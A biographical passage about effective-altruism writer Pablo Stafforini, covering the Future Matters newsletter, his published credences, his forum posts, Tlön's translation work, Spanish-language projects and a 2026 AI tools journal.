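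The editors of Future Matters sometimes asked a guest to look for weaknesses. In the March 2023 issue, they asked Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy analyst, how the central assumption of his model of AI progress could be wrong and how that would affect his estimates. The model treats an AI system's capability as the computing power used to train it multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Davidson replied that a completely new approach could make progress much faster, or that current methods could stall halfway. The editors paused the newsletter with that issue, its ninth, to decide on its future direction.

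### His own views on AI

Stafforini published some of his own credences in *My beliefs, updated*, which revises a list from 2015 and covers subjects ranging from aesthetic value to artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). The list is better evidence of his views than the newsletter, which has two editors and mostly summarises other people's work. He also rates the "resilience" of each credence, which is meant to show whether more thought would change it. He gives 100 per cent to the view that aesthetic value is subjective, but he is presumably rounding, since no evidence could change a credence of exactly 100 per cent.

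Stafforini has no known dated estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. In a forum discussion, another user said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, had doubted in about 2015 that deep learning was the best route to general intelligence. Stafforini asked for the original post and wrote that, if the claim was true, it would count against Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster.

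### Tlön and recent work

The forum lists 30 posts by Stafforini, under the name Pablo, between the publication of *The Precipice* and March 2025. Nine are issues of *Future Matters*, and about half of the 30 point readers to someone else's article, book or report, or to a news story. The two most popular were links to the final report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and to the physicist Michael Nielsen's notes on effective altruism.

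Stafforini's later work was increasingly for readers of languages other than English. Tlön translates into several languages, and *Future Matters* had already appeared in Spanish as well as English. In May 2024 he and two colleagues announced a Spanish-language podcast, *La bisagra de la historia* ("The hinge of history"). Around that time he moved back to his native Buenos Aires after years of living nomadically. In March 2025 he helped launch the site altruismoeficaz.net, whose name is Spanish for "effective altruism". It is not clear whether Tlön has worked on a Spanish edition of *The Precipice*.

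Translators have to make many small decisions about meaning, especially with technical terms such as "existential risk", though the author is still responsible for the argument. They also choose which works to translate, and so influence which arguments new readers meet first.

Stafforini's most recent known project is *AI journal* (Stafforini, 2026), what he calls an informal study diary about using AI tools better. An entry from 18 April 2026 covers Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the instructions a person writes when handing it a task.
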